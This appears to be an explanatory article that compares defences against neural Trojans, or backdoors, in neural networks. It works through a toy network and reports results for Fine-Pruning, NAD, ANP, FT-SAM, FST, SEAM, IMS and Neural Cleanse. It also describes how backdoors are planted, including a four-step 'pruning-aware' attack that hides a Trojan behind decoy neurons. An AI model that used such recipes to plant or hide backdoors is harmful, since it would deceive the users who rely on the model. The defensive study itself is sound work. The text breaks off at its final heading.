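# Three defences against neural Trojans compared: correcting the model, reversing the trigger and bypassing it at the input

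## What is a neural Trojan, and what are the three ways to disarm one?

A neural Trojan is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The output that the attacker wants on those inputs is the target label. On every other input the network behaves as its user expects. Researchers also call a neural Trojan a "backdoor". The name "Trojan" comes from older Trojan horse programs, which leave an infected computer working normally while they serve someone else in the background. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) discusses this parallel at length. *BadNets* (2017) describes a well-known early case, a classifier of US street signs that handles ordinary signs correctly but labels a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a special sticker on it.

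Someone who wants to keep a network that has a Trojan has three broad options. Model correction changes the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to disable the Trojan, without first identifying the trigger. Trigger-based reversing estimates the trigger from the network itself, then uses that estimate to repair the network. Input bypassing leaves the network unchanged and cleans each input before the network receives it.

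A toy network, small enough to work through by hand, makes these terms concrete. Its input is an image of 16 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Seven pixels carry evidence for class A, another seven carry evidence for class B, and the last two sit in corners and have nothing to do with either class. The network computes two scores and outputs the class with the higher one:

- score of A = sum of the seven A pixels
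- score of B = sum of the seven B pixels + 20h, where h = max(0, corner1 + corner2 − 1)

The quantity h represents one neuron in a larger network. It stays at zero while either corner is dark. A clean A image, with its seven pixels fully lit and the rest dark, scores 7 for A and 0 for B, so the network outputs A. Lighting both corners makes h equal to 1 and raises the B score to 20, so the network outputs B. Here the trigger is the pair of lit corners, the target label is B, and the Trojan is the term 20h.

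### How a Trojan gets into a network

In the research literature, attackers most often plant a Trojan through the training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes the procedure. The attacker adds the trigger to a small fraction of the training examples. In a "dirty-label" attack, the attacker also changes the labels of those examples to the target label. A network trained on the mixture learns its intended task, but also learns to output the target label when the trigger is present. In the toy case, the attacker would light both corners in some A images and label them B.

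Anyone who checks the images against their labels may notice dirty labels. A "clean-label" attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. It typically needs more poisoned examples, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025). But *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes an attack on face recognition that used a pair of glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with as few as 50 poisoned samples.

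A dishonest trainer has more freedom than someone who can only tamper with data. Many users pay an outside company to train a network, or download one that a stranger has trained, and the trainer then controls the data, the training code and the finished weights. *BadNets* describes this situation, in which the delivered network performs excellently on the user's private validation set. After the experimenters retrained the street-sign network for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. This was an early sign that ordinary retraining can fail to erase a Trojan, though this retraining was not designed as a defence.

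An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. One attack that Wang and colleagues review flipped just 84 of the 88 million bits that stored a model and reached a success rate of up to 92%. Writing the term 20h into the toy network by hand would be the same kind of attack. A rarer variant hides the Trojan in the architecture, for instance in a doctored activation function. This is easier to catch because a buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design.

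A trigger can be universal, meaning that one fixed pattern works on any input, like the lit corners, or sample-specific, meaning that the pattern differs from input to input. Some Trojans respond only when the trigger appears on inputs from one particular class. Any defence that begins by guessing what a trigger looks like must account for these differences.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

The usual test of a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. The usual measure of a Trojan is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Both can be high at once: if the toy network's test set contains only clear A and B images with dark corners, its clean accuracy is 100%, and its ASR on A images is also 100%.

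The user can measure only one of the two, because computing an ASR requires triggered inputs and the user does not know the trigger. Testing every possible input is infeasible outside toy cases. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels number 2 to the power of 784, or about 10 to the power of 236. So the success rates in this literature generally come from experimenters who planted the Trojan themselves or got the trigger from whoever did. In practice, a defender has to act without knowing the ASR, both before and after a repair.

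Some attackers poison training data simply to make a model bad at everything, and NIST notes that routine accuracy monitoring usually exposes them. A Trojan is harder to detect because it leaves accuracy unchanged. Even an odd error doesn't prove much, because neural networks make mistakes anyway and the buyer has no clean copy of the model to compare against.

TrojAI, a research programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity began in 2020, faced this difficulty in practice. It dealt with models whose training the user had not controlled. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two persistent sources of false alarms. Badly trained networks consistently misclassify some categories, which can look like a Trojan. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered after training to fool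 a network, can also make a clean model appear to have one. The programme also found "natural" Trojans, shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these without planting anything. Whether a behaviour counts as a Trojan therefore depends partly on how it arose, which the defender often cannot observe.

### Where the three-way division comes from

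The names of the three strategies come from surveys. Wang and colleagues grouped model correction and trigger-based reversing as ways of restoring compromised models, and put bypassing under a separate heading. The division probably comes from *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, a 2020 review by Liu, Mondal and others that Wang and colleagues cite.

In the toy network, correction removes the neuron h or shrinks its weight from 20 to below 7, so that the network still classifies a fully lit A image as A when both corners are lit. Reversing searches for a small change that makes the network classify A images as B, finds the two corners, and then trains the network to answer A when they are lit. Bypassing darkens the corners of every incoming image and leaves the weight at 20. Fine-Pruning is a standard example of correction, Neural Cleanse of reversing, and Februus of bypassing.

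Reversing the trigger overlaps with correcting the model. Its first step, the search for the trigger, is distinctive, but its second step changes the weights using the same methods as correction, which are pruning (removing neurons or weights) and further training. The surveys classify it differently. Wang and colleagues group it with correction in their text but give it a separate row in their summary table. Reese and colleagues treat trigger inversion mainly as a way to detect Trojans, since a small pattern that reliably forces one output is evidence of tampering. For mitigation, they count trigger reconstruction followed by pruning as a form of model correction. NIST makes trigger reconstruction a class of its own and lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) under model sanitization.

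| | Retraining and pruning | Recovering the trigger | Cleaning inputs | Refusing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Model correction | Trigger-based reversing | Bypassing | Trigger detection; input filtering |
| Reese and colleagues | Model correction | Mainly detection; correction if pruning follows | Input purification | Sample rejection |
| NIST | Model sanitization | Trigger reconstruction | No class | No class |

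Reversing the trigger and correcting the model are worth separating in a comparison because they fail for different reasons, though reversing can reasonably be seen as a first step towards correction. A repair that starts from a recovered trigger has a specific target, but it depends on the search finding something close to the real trigger. Reese and colleagues warn that inversion methods assume a small, consistent trigger. Plain retraining does not rely on that assumption, but it is done without direct information about what to remove.

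Sample rejection, the last column of the table, is easy to confuse with bypassing because both work on inputs while the network is in use. A rejecting system gives no answer when it judges an input suspicious, whereas a bypassing system cleans every input and always gives an answer. Cleaning a harmless image may blur it a little, but the network will usually still get it right, while rejecting the image leaves the user with no answer. Rejection also lets an attacker do some harm, because a sticker on a stop sign can no longer make the car read a speed limit but can still leave it without a reading of the sign. Some researchers group the two defences together. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) has a single class of "inference stage" defences, which covers both detecting triggered samples and destroying the trigger's features.

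Other classifications divide defences differently. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) sorts them by whether they apply before, during or after training. Abad and colleagues do the same, and find that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed are post-training. Someone who receives a finished network can use only post-training defences, and that class is too broad to help them choose one. *REFINE* (2025) comes closer to the division used here, separating defences that pre-process the input from those that eliminate the backdoor by modifying parameters or controlling training. But DeepSweep, a defence that *REFINE* describes, fits both groups because it fine-tunes the model and also transforms the inputs.

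### The first side-by-side test

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) imagined a company that buys a trained network from a vendor and cannot inspect how the vendor trained it. In an early experiment, they tested correction and bypassing on the same Trojaned networks. They also tested anomaly detection, a kind of sample rejection, but not trigger recovery.

The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. It was tiny by present standards, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 neurons and 10 outputs. The triggers were images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. The experimenters gave 864 of these a label chosen by the attacker and mixed them with 60,000 handwritten digits, so the triggers made up about 1.4% of the training data. They trained ten Trojaned networks this way, one for each target label from 0 to 9, and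 one clean network for comparison.

The Trojaned networks gave 152 further printed 4s the attacker's label 99.2% of the time on average. On 10,000 handwritten test digits, they averaged 97.77% accuracy, against 97.97% for the clean network. A buyer would not have had the clean network to compare with, and even if they had, such a small gap would have given them no reason to worry.

To correct the model, Liu and colleagues continued training each network only on correctly labelled handwritten digits, hoping to overwrite the Trojan. The ASR fell below 10% with more than 10,000 digits and reached 5.9% with 12,000, a fifth of the original training set. Clean accuracy dropped by about two percentage points in the clean network and in the Trojaned ones. They suggested that the smaller training set may have represented handwritten digits less well than the full one.

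To bypass the Trojan, they placed an autoencoder in front of the network. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs an approximation of it. They trained it on the 60,000 handwritten digits to minimise the average squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, so it reproduced handwritten digits well but distorted other images. Printed 4s came out so distorted that a person could not always tell which digit they showed, and the attack failed on 90.2% of them. Clean accuracy fell by 2.36 points in the Trojaned networks, to 95.41%, and by 1.00 point in the clean one.

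The anomaly detection defence used ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per digit, and rejected any image that none of them recognised. These classifiers can be trained without examples of triggers, which the defender does not have. Decision trees did far better than support vector machines as the classifiers.

| Defence | Triggers stopped | Cost on ordinary digits | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
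| Retraining | 94.1% | About 2 points of accuracy | Weights that can be changed; labelled digits |
| Autoencoder | 90.2% | 2.36 points of accuracy | Unlabelled digits; no access to the network's internals |
| Anomaly detection, decision trees | 99.8% | 12.2% refused | Labelled digits; no access to the network's internals |
| Anomaly detection, support vector machines | 72.6% | 13.4% refused | Labelled digits; no access to the network's internals |

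Decision trees stop the most triggers, but they also refuse about one ordinary digit in eight. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, the system would refuse about 122 harmless images for every trigger it caught. Liu and colleagues recommended it only where a triggered Trojan would be very damaging and a moderate rate of false alarms was tolerable. The autoencoder had the fewest requirements and would work even if the vendor had locked the weights in hardware.

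The gap between 94.1% and 90.2% is weaker evidence for retraining than it looks. One of the ten networks had 4 as its target label, and 4 is also the correct reading of a printed 4. A defence that removed every Trojan could still leave that network answering "4" each time, which by itself would put the average ASR at 10%. Both leftover rates, 5.9% and 9.8%, are below that. With the autoencoder in place, the Trojaned networks gave the same output as the clean network on 96.8% of the printed 4s. The Trojan can therefore have changed at most 3.2% of the outputs, so it probably did not cause most of the 9.8%. The experimenters gave no matching figure for retraining, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which defence removed more of the attack.

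The choice of trigger matters even more for how far these results generalise. A printed 4 is a whole image that isn't a handwritten digit, the kind of input that an autoencoder trained on handwriting will distort and an anomaly detector will flag. Most later work uses triggers that cover part of an otherwise ordinary image, like the sticker on the stop sign. The defence then has to destroy a small patch while leaving the rest of the image readable, and the 2017 results provide little evidence of how well an autoencoder would do that.

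## How do retraining and pruning correct a Trojaned model?

The simplest way to correct a Trojaned network is to fine-tune it on clean, correctly labelled data. This worked fairly well in the 2017 test on handwritten digits, but the toy network shows how it can fail completely.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm measures the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. It then works out how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, which is that weight's gradient, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the weight of 20 that connects h to the B score:

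- gradient of the weight = gradient of the B score × h

Every clean image has dark corners, so h is 0, the gradient is 0, and the weight stays at 20. The weights leading into h don't change either, because max(0, corner1 + corner2 − 1) is flat when the corners are dark. Adding more clean images makes no difference. Weight decay, a common option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would eventually wear the Trojan down, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0001, that would take more than half a million steps.

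Pruning works much better here. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average output (activation) of each neuron, and removes the least active ones. The average for h is 0, so the defender removes h first. An A image with both corners lit then scores 7 for A and 0 for B, and clean images score the same as before.

### Fine-Pruning and the attacker who expects it

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested both ideas on three published attacks. Its first author is Kang Liu, not the Yuntao Liu of the 2017 test. In the first attack, a particular pair of sunglasses made a face recogniser identify any wearer as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a recogniser of spoken digits raise its answer by one. In the third, a Post-it note made a traffic-sign detector misread the sign. This last attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer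 suited the attacker, so the paper defines its success rate as the fraction of clean accuracy lost when the note was present.

They pruned neurons from the last convolutional layer, which scans for local patterns, and stopped when accuracy on clean validation data had dropped by 4%. Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on all inputs, so nothing changed. Next came neurons that were activated only by triggered inputs, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply. After that, pruning reached neurons that clean inputs needed. The ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, but clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. The final ASR was 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for signs.

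An attacker who expects pruning can prepare for it. Liu and colleagues built such a "pruning-aware" attack in four steps:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Prune the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs.
3. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the Trojan and the ordinary task have to share neurons. If it can't learn both, restore a neuron and try again.
4. Put the other pruned neurons back, lowering their biases (the constants added to their inputs) so that they stay dormant.

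The restored neurons act as decoys, so a defender who prunes by activation removes them first and leaves the Trojan intact. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced the attack success rate. In the speech network, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% without the decoys.

Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. In a baseline attack, pruning removes the Trojan and fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. In a pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but the Trojan is in neurons that clean data activates, so fine-tuning can change them.

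| Attack | ASR with no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, baseline | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, baseline | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and accuracy on traffic signs rose. It was still least effective against the traffic-sign attacks, where the attack success rate fell from 99% to 29% for the baseline attack and from 90% to 37% for the pruning-aware one. These attacks were untargeted, which makes them harder to defeat because every error on a triggered sign counts as a success. Even a network without a Trojan might misclassify some signs with a note stuck on them.

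The speech results don't quite fit the explanation. If sharing neurons exposes a Trojan to fine-tuning, then fine-tuning alone should have worked on the pruning-aware speech network, but it left an ASR of 52%. A variant of the toy network suggests a possible reason. Suppose the attacker drops h and adds 5 × corner1 + 5 × corner2 to the neuron that sums the B pixels. Lighting both corners adds 10 to the B score, enough to beat a clean A image's 7. Clean B images activate this neuron, so pruning it would ruin the classifier. Fine-tuning updates the neuron's weights on lit pixels but leaves the Trojan intact, because the corners are dark in every clean image and the gradients on their weights are still zero.

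### Why larger networks resist fine-tuning

Few neurons in a large network are as completely dormant as h, so fine-tuning usually has some effect, though often a small one. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Trojaned classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The Trojan came from the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture. After 100 passes (epochs) through 5% of the clean training data, the ASR had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The network already classified the clean images well, so its loss was low and its gradients were tiny, and they were no larger for the neurons most involved in the Trojan than for the others.

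The share of poisoned training examples also matters, and surprisingly, fine-tuning works better when that share is larger. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning worked when 10% or more of the training data was poisoned and mostly failed at 5% or less. With 1% and 0.5% poisoning, it reduced the average attack success rate over four attacks only from 89.9% to 74.4%. Retraining just the last layer did nothing.

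They traced this to the network's features, the internal values that the last layer uses to choose a class. With heavy poisoning, triggered images formed their own cluster, which a retrained last layer could separate from the target class, but with light poisoning the triggered images lay among genuine images of that class. Poisoning less data may therefore make a Trojan harder to remove, as well as lowering the attacker's risk of discovery.

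Min and colleagues could remove Blended at 10% poisoning by fine-tuning, but Zhu and colleagues could not. Their networks and training settings differed, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can matter a great deal. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned a network on 500 clean images. Doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the ASR for Blended from 47% to 10%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%. A defender can measure the loss of clean accuracy but not the fall in ASR.

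How the attacker planted the Trojan may also matter. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trojans an attacker writes directly into the weights often survive simple fine-tuning. Methods developed after Fine-Pruning mostly try to focus changes on the weights that carry the Trojan.

### Learning from a fine-tuned copy

Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, uses two copies of the Trojaned network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data and then freezes it as the "teacher". The other copy, the "student", trains on the same data with an extra term in its loss:

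- loss = classification loss + β × total distance between the teacher's and student's attention maps

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. Its value at each position is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs. NAD scales each map to the same overall magnitude and compares the two networks' maps at several depths. β sets the weight of this comparison.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. Over six attacks, its method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 7.2% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. On the same models, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 37.4% and Fine-Pruning left 67.0%.

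Oddly, a student can end up cleaner than a teacher that has only had ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens the response to the trigger in many places, and that a map which adds up the responses passes on the combined effect. They also argue that the maps send gradients to Trojan neurons that clean images do not activate. This can't be true of a neuron that is exactly zero, like h, because the gradient of h² is also zero there, but it could be true of neurons that respond weakly.

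The experimenters chose a different β for each attack to get the 7.2%, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. They recommend raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level, but they did not get the 7.2% that way. A successor to NAD, *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022), matches the relations between attention maps as well as the maps themselves. It describes the ASR that NAD leaves as "non-negligible" and reports reducing it by 94.85% in the best case.

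### Shaking the weights to find the Trojan

In Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), Wu and Wang instead looked for small changes to the neurons that would make a network perform as badly as possible on clean images. Each neuron's weights and bias could grow or shrink by a limited percentage. Trojaned networks lost accuracy more easily than clean ones, and most of their errors assigned the target label even though no trigger was present, apparently because the changes had activated the Trojan.

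ANP turns this into a pruning rule. It gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, starting at 1. It then looks for masks m that minimise

- α × L(m) + (1 − α) × the largest value of L(m, δ) for any allowed change δ

Here L(m) is the loss on clean images with the masks in place, and L(m, δ) is the same loss with the neurons also perturbed by δ. The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that can raise the loss most when perturbed. The algorithm alternates between a step that changes δ to raise the loss and a step that changes m to lower it. At the end, the defender deletes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning.

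The method needs little data because it has few numbers to learn. A ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Wu and Wang describe the method as insensitive to its settings, but some combinations worked badly. With changes of up to 40%, searching for the worst δ in a single step left an ASR of 0.5% on Blended, while ten steps left 31%, because the stronger search made too many harmless neurons appear to be part of the Trojan. With changes of up to 10%, ten steps worked better, leaving an ASR of 0.9% compared with 65% for one step. Since a defender can't measure the ASR, Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack first.

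Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, or FT-SAM, also looks for the worst nearby change, but then trains the weights instead of deleting neurons. Zhu and colleagues had noticed that neurons involved in a Trojan tend to have large weights. Their objective is

- minimise over w the largest value of L(w + ε), for changes ε within a budget ρ

where w stands for all the weights and L is again the loss on clean images. The budget measures each change relative to the size of its weight, so large weights can move further. In each step, the algorithm estimates the worst ε from the current gradient, computes a new gradient at w + ε, and uses that to update the original w. A network that already fits the clean data has tiny gradients where it stands but larger ones a short distance away, so FT-SAM can move weights that ordinary fine-tuning leaves almost unchanged.

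With 5% clean data, FT-SAM cut the average ASR across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 2.5%, and average clean accuracy rose slightly. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 categories, the ASR fell from 89.6% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 52.2%. FT-SAM also improved other repairs when it replaced their fine-tuning step. For instance, the ASR of the Blended attack after ANP was 42% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.6% with FT-SAM.

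Neither ANP nor FT-SAM would remove the original toy Trojan. Changing the bias of h from −1 to −0.6, the most that a 40% limit allows, still leaves h at zero on every clean image, so ANP does not lower h's mask. FT-SAM calculates ε from gradients, which are zero for h, so it does not perturb h's weights. Pruning by activation finds h immediately but misses a Trojan in shared neurons, where ANP and FT-SAM do well. This may partly explain why combining methods works.

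### Resetting the last layer, or the whole network

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) can reach even a fully dormant neuron because one of its terms does not depend on data. Min and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random ones and then trained the whole network to minimise

- classification loss + α × (w · w_original)

where w is the new last layer, w_original is the Trojaned one, and the dot means multiplying the matching weights and adding up the results. The sum is large when the layers are similar, so minimising it drives them apart. The method also keeps the overall size of w equal to that of w_original, since otherwise training could lower the sum without limit by making w enormous.

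In the toy network, the weight on h was originally 20. With α at 0.2, the new term gives this weight a constant gradient of 4, which steadily lowers it, eventually below zero, whatever the images contain. The useful pixel weights were originally 1, so the term's effect on them is 20 times weaker, and training on clean images counteracts it. In a deep network, the earlier layers also have to produce different features to suit the new last layer. Min and colleagues consider this the main benefit because it separates triggered images from the target class.

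Two simpler methods preceded FST. Starting from a random last layer and fine-tuning the whole model left an average ASR of 52.6% at low poisoning rates. Freezing the random layer and training only the earlier ones left 15.1%, but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. FST did better on both measures. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data and 10 epochs, it left an average ASR of 0.52% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the ASR to 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

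Reese and colleagues describe ETF-FT, a method from the TrojAI programme that is related to the frozen-layer version. It sets the last layer's weights to a highly symmetric arrangement, freezes them, and fine-tunes the other layers on clean data, which need not come from the original training set. The method is based on the observation that training normally produces such symmetry and Trojans disturb it. It also works on transformers, the architecture behind language models. MergeGuard, from the same team, gradually replaces the non-linear functions between neighbouring layers with linear ones until the layers can merge, which removes neurons associated with the Trojan. It can make a transformer up to 15% smaller without losing accuracy.

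Selective Amnesia (SEAM) goes furthest, first training the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the Trojan. Retraining with correct labels then restores the ordinary task but not the Trojan, because nothing in the clean data teaches it. SEAM relies on the Trojan sharing weights with the ordinary task, since random labels on clean images would not disturb a neuron like h.

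According to *Selective Amnesia* (2022), the forgetting stage needed clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set on three image datasets, and recovery needed 10%. For models from the TrojAI competition, 0.1% was enough for recovery. The results are in terms of "fidelity", which rewards a repair for removing the Trojan and keeping accuracy. TrojAI calculates it as

- fidelity = fraction of the ASR removed × fraction of clean accuracy kept

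A repair that removes 90% of the ASR and keeps 95% of the accuracy has a fidelity of 0.86. SEAM scored highly, but cruder methods can do badly. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, Reese and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.52 for simple weight pruning. Pruning did even more damage to networks without a Trojan, leaving them with a clean accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.71 for Trojaned ones. That matters to a defender who wants to repair a network just in case it has a Trojan.

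### Masks that work in both directions

By 2025, fine-tuning methods generally outperformed pruning. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called IMS to narrow this gap. Earlier pruning methods learn a single mask that should remove the Trojan. IMS also learns an inverse mask, which should remove the ordinary task and keep the Trojan. Separate "selection" values mark the parts of the network that both tasks need, and neither mask removes those parts.

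IMS begins by finding masks for which the normally masked network agrees with the original on clean images and the inversely masked one disagrees. It then alternates between two problems:

- Find a change to each clean image that makes the original network give a different answer, and makes the inversely masked network give that same new answer. Such a change probably works through the Trojan, because the inverse mask has removed much of the ordinary task.
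- Adjust the masks and selection values so that the normally masked network gives its original answer to the changed images, while the conditions on the inverse mask still hold.

The first problem resembles trigger recovery, except that IMS looks for a separate change to each image rather than one common trigger. Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. Besides the ASR, they measured how well each repair restored correct classification of triggered images. A repaired network could have a low ASR because it no longer classifies a triggered stop sign as a speed limit sign, yet still misclassify it as something else. The table gives median scores multiplied by 100, in the order ASR, recovery gap and relative loss of clean accuracy. Lower is better for all three.

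| Method | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5 / 66.5 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 56.1 / 6.2 | 12.4 / 36.7 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 65.8 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 58.5 / 0.0 | 16.7 / 56.9 / 0.0 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 55.3 / 19.0 | 4.8 / 33.7 / 3.6 | 3.3 / 15.5 / 0.0 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 38.9 / 17.3 | 4.7 / 28.5 / 9.8 | 4.2 / 21.2 / 6.5 |

IMS is a clear improvement on earlier pruning. It restores correct answers better than FT-SAM when very little data is available, but FT-SAM does better on all three measures with 100 images per class. Even the best recovery gap in the table, 15.5, is several times larger than the corresponding ASR, so reporting only the ASR makes repairs look more complete than they are. In an early trial on vision transformers, IMS left an ASR below 7% for two attacks but at least 67% for a third, which used a different trigger for each image.

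### How the scores hold up in other tests

Most of these methods looked best in the paper that introduced them. The table below shows the ASR, in percent, remaining after repair in five sets of experiments. The figures are averages, except for Dunnett and colleagues' medians, which come from tests with 10 images per class. "Own" marks a method the experimenters developed themselves.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Wu and Wang | Zhu and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues |
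|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.4 | 12.4 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 67.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 | – | 6.0 |
| NAD | 7.2 (own) | – | 23.7 | – | – |
| ANP | – | 1.2 (own) | 30.1 | 7.9 | 25.2 |
| FT-SAM | – | – | 2.5 (own) | 22.1 | 4.8 |
| FST | – | – | – | 0.5 (own) | – |
| IMS | – | – | – | – | 4.7 (own) |

The columns use different networks, attacks and amounts of clean data, so a change along a row doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. Li and colleagues, for example, used a network with few neurons in its last convolutional layer, and they suspect that clean and Trojan behaviour were too mixed there for Fine-Pruning to separate. Min and colleagues used low poisoning rates and a simplified version of FT-SAM. Still, the later tests are closer than the original ones to what a defender faces, which is an unknown attack on a network that nobody has tuned the method for. On that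 basis, FT-SAM has the best record of the methods that other groups have tested, and FST's 0.5% needs confirmation from another group.

An average can also hide attacks that survive the repair. ANP's average of 7.9% in the tests by Min and colleagues includes one clean-label attack, with 0.5% poisoning, that still succeeded 98% of the time after the repair. Reese and colleagues say that removing a Trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. Some Trojans that seem to have gone can return.

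## How does a defender recover a trigger and use it to repair the model?

Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change the toy network's Trojan because the corners aren't lit in any of those images. A defender who knew the trigger could light both corners in some A images, keep the label A, and train on them. That would make h equal to 1, and training would then lower h's weight from 20. Trigger-based reversing is meant to produce such images when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

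### Searching for the smallest pattern

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the search that most later methods build on. They describe a trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern, Δ, gives a colour for each pixel. The mask, m, gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

- altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × Δ

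The defender picks a label, freezes the network's weights, and uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

- classification loss for that label on altered clean images + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term favours patterns that send every image to the chosen label, and the second favours small ones. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the images still get that label. Since the defender doesn't know the target label, the search must run once for each label, which makes it slow for networks with many labels.

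Every label has some pattern that will make the model choose it, because a large enough picture of a stop sign will make any image look like a stop sign. A Trojan provides a shortcut to its target label, so the pattern for that label should be much smaller than the others. In the toy network, lighting the two corners turns a clean A image into a B. Turning a clean B image into an A takes eight changed pixels, because B leads by 7 and each change to an A or B pixel closes the gap by 1, so seven changes only produce a tie.

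Mask values can be fractions, so the real search would find a trigger with an even smaller mask. If the brightness of the two corners adds up to slightly more than 1.35, h is slightly more than 0.35 and the B score passes 7. The recovered trigger can therefore be weaker than the attacker's. The search can also miss the trigger. If the corners' brightness adds up to less than 1 at the start, h is 0 and the gradient doesn't push the search to brighten the corners, so it changes A and B pixels instead.

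To decide whether a mask is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index for each label:

- anomaly index = distance of the mask size from the median ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median of those distances. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender treats a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

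Suppose a network with ten labels produces masks of sizes 12, 60, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. The median is 71. The sizes' distances from the median are 59, 11, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13, and the median of these distances is 5, or 7.41 after scaling. The label whose mask has size 12 scores 59 ÷ 7.41, or about 8, and no other label scores above 1.8.

The index relies on most labels being clean. If five of the ten labels had masks of size 12 and the other five kept their sizes of 72 to 84, the median would be 42 and the scaled deviation 44.5, so the infected labels would score only 0.67. The toy network has the same problem because it has only two labels, whose mask sizes of 2 and 8 are equally far from their median, so both score 0.67.

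### Repairing the network with the recovered trigger

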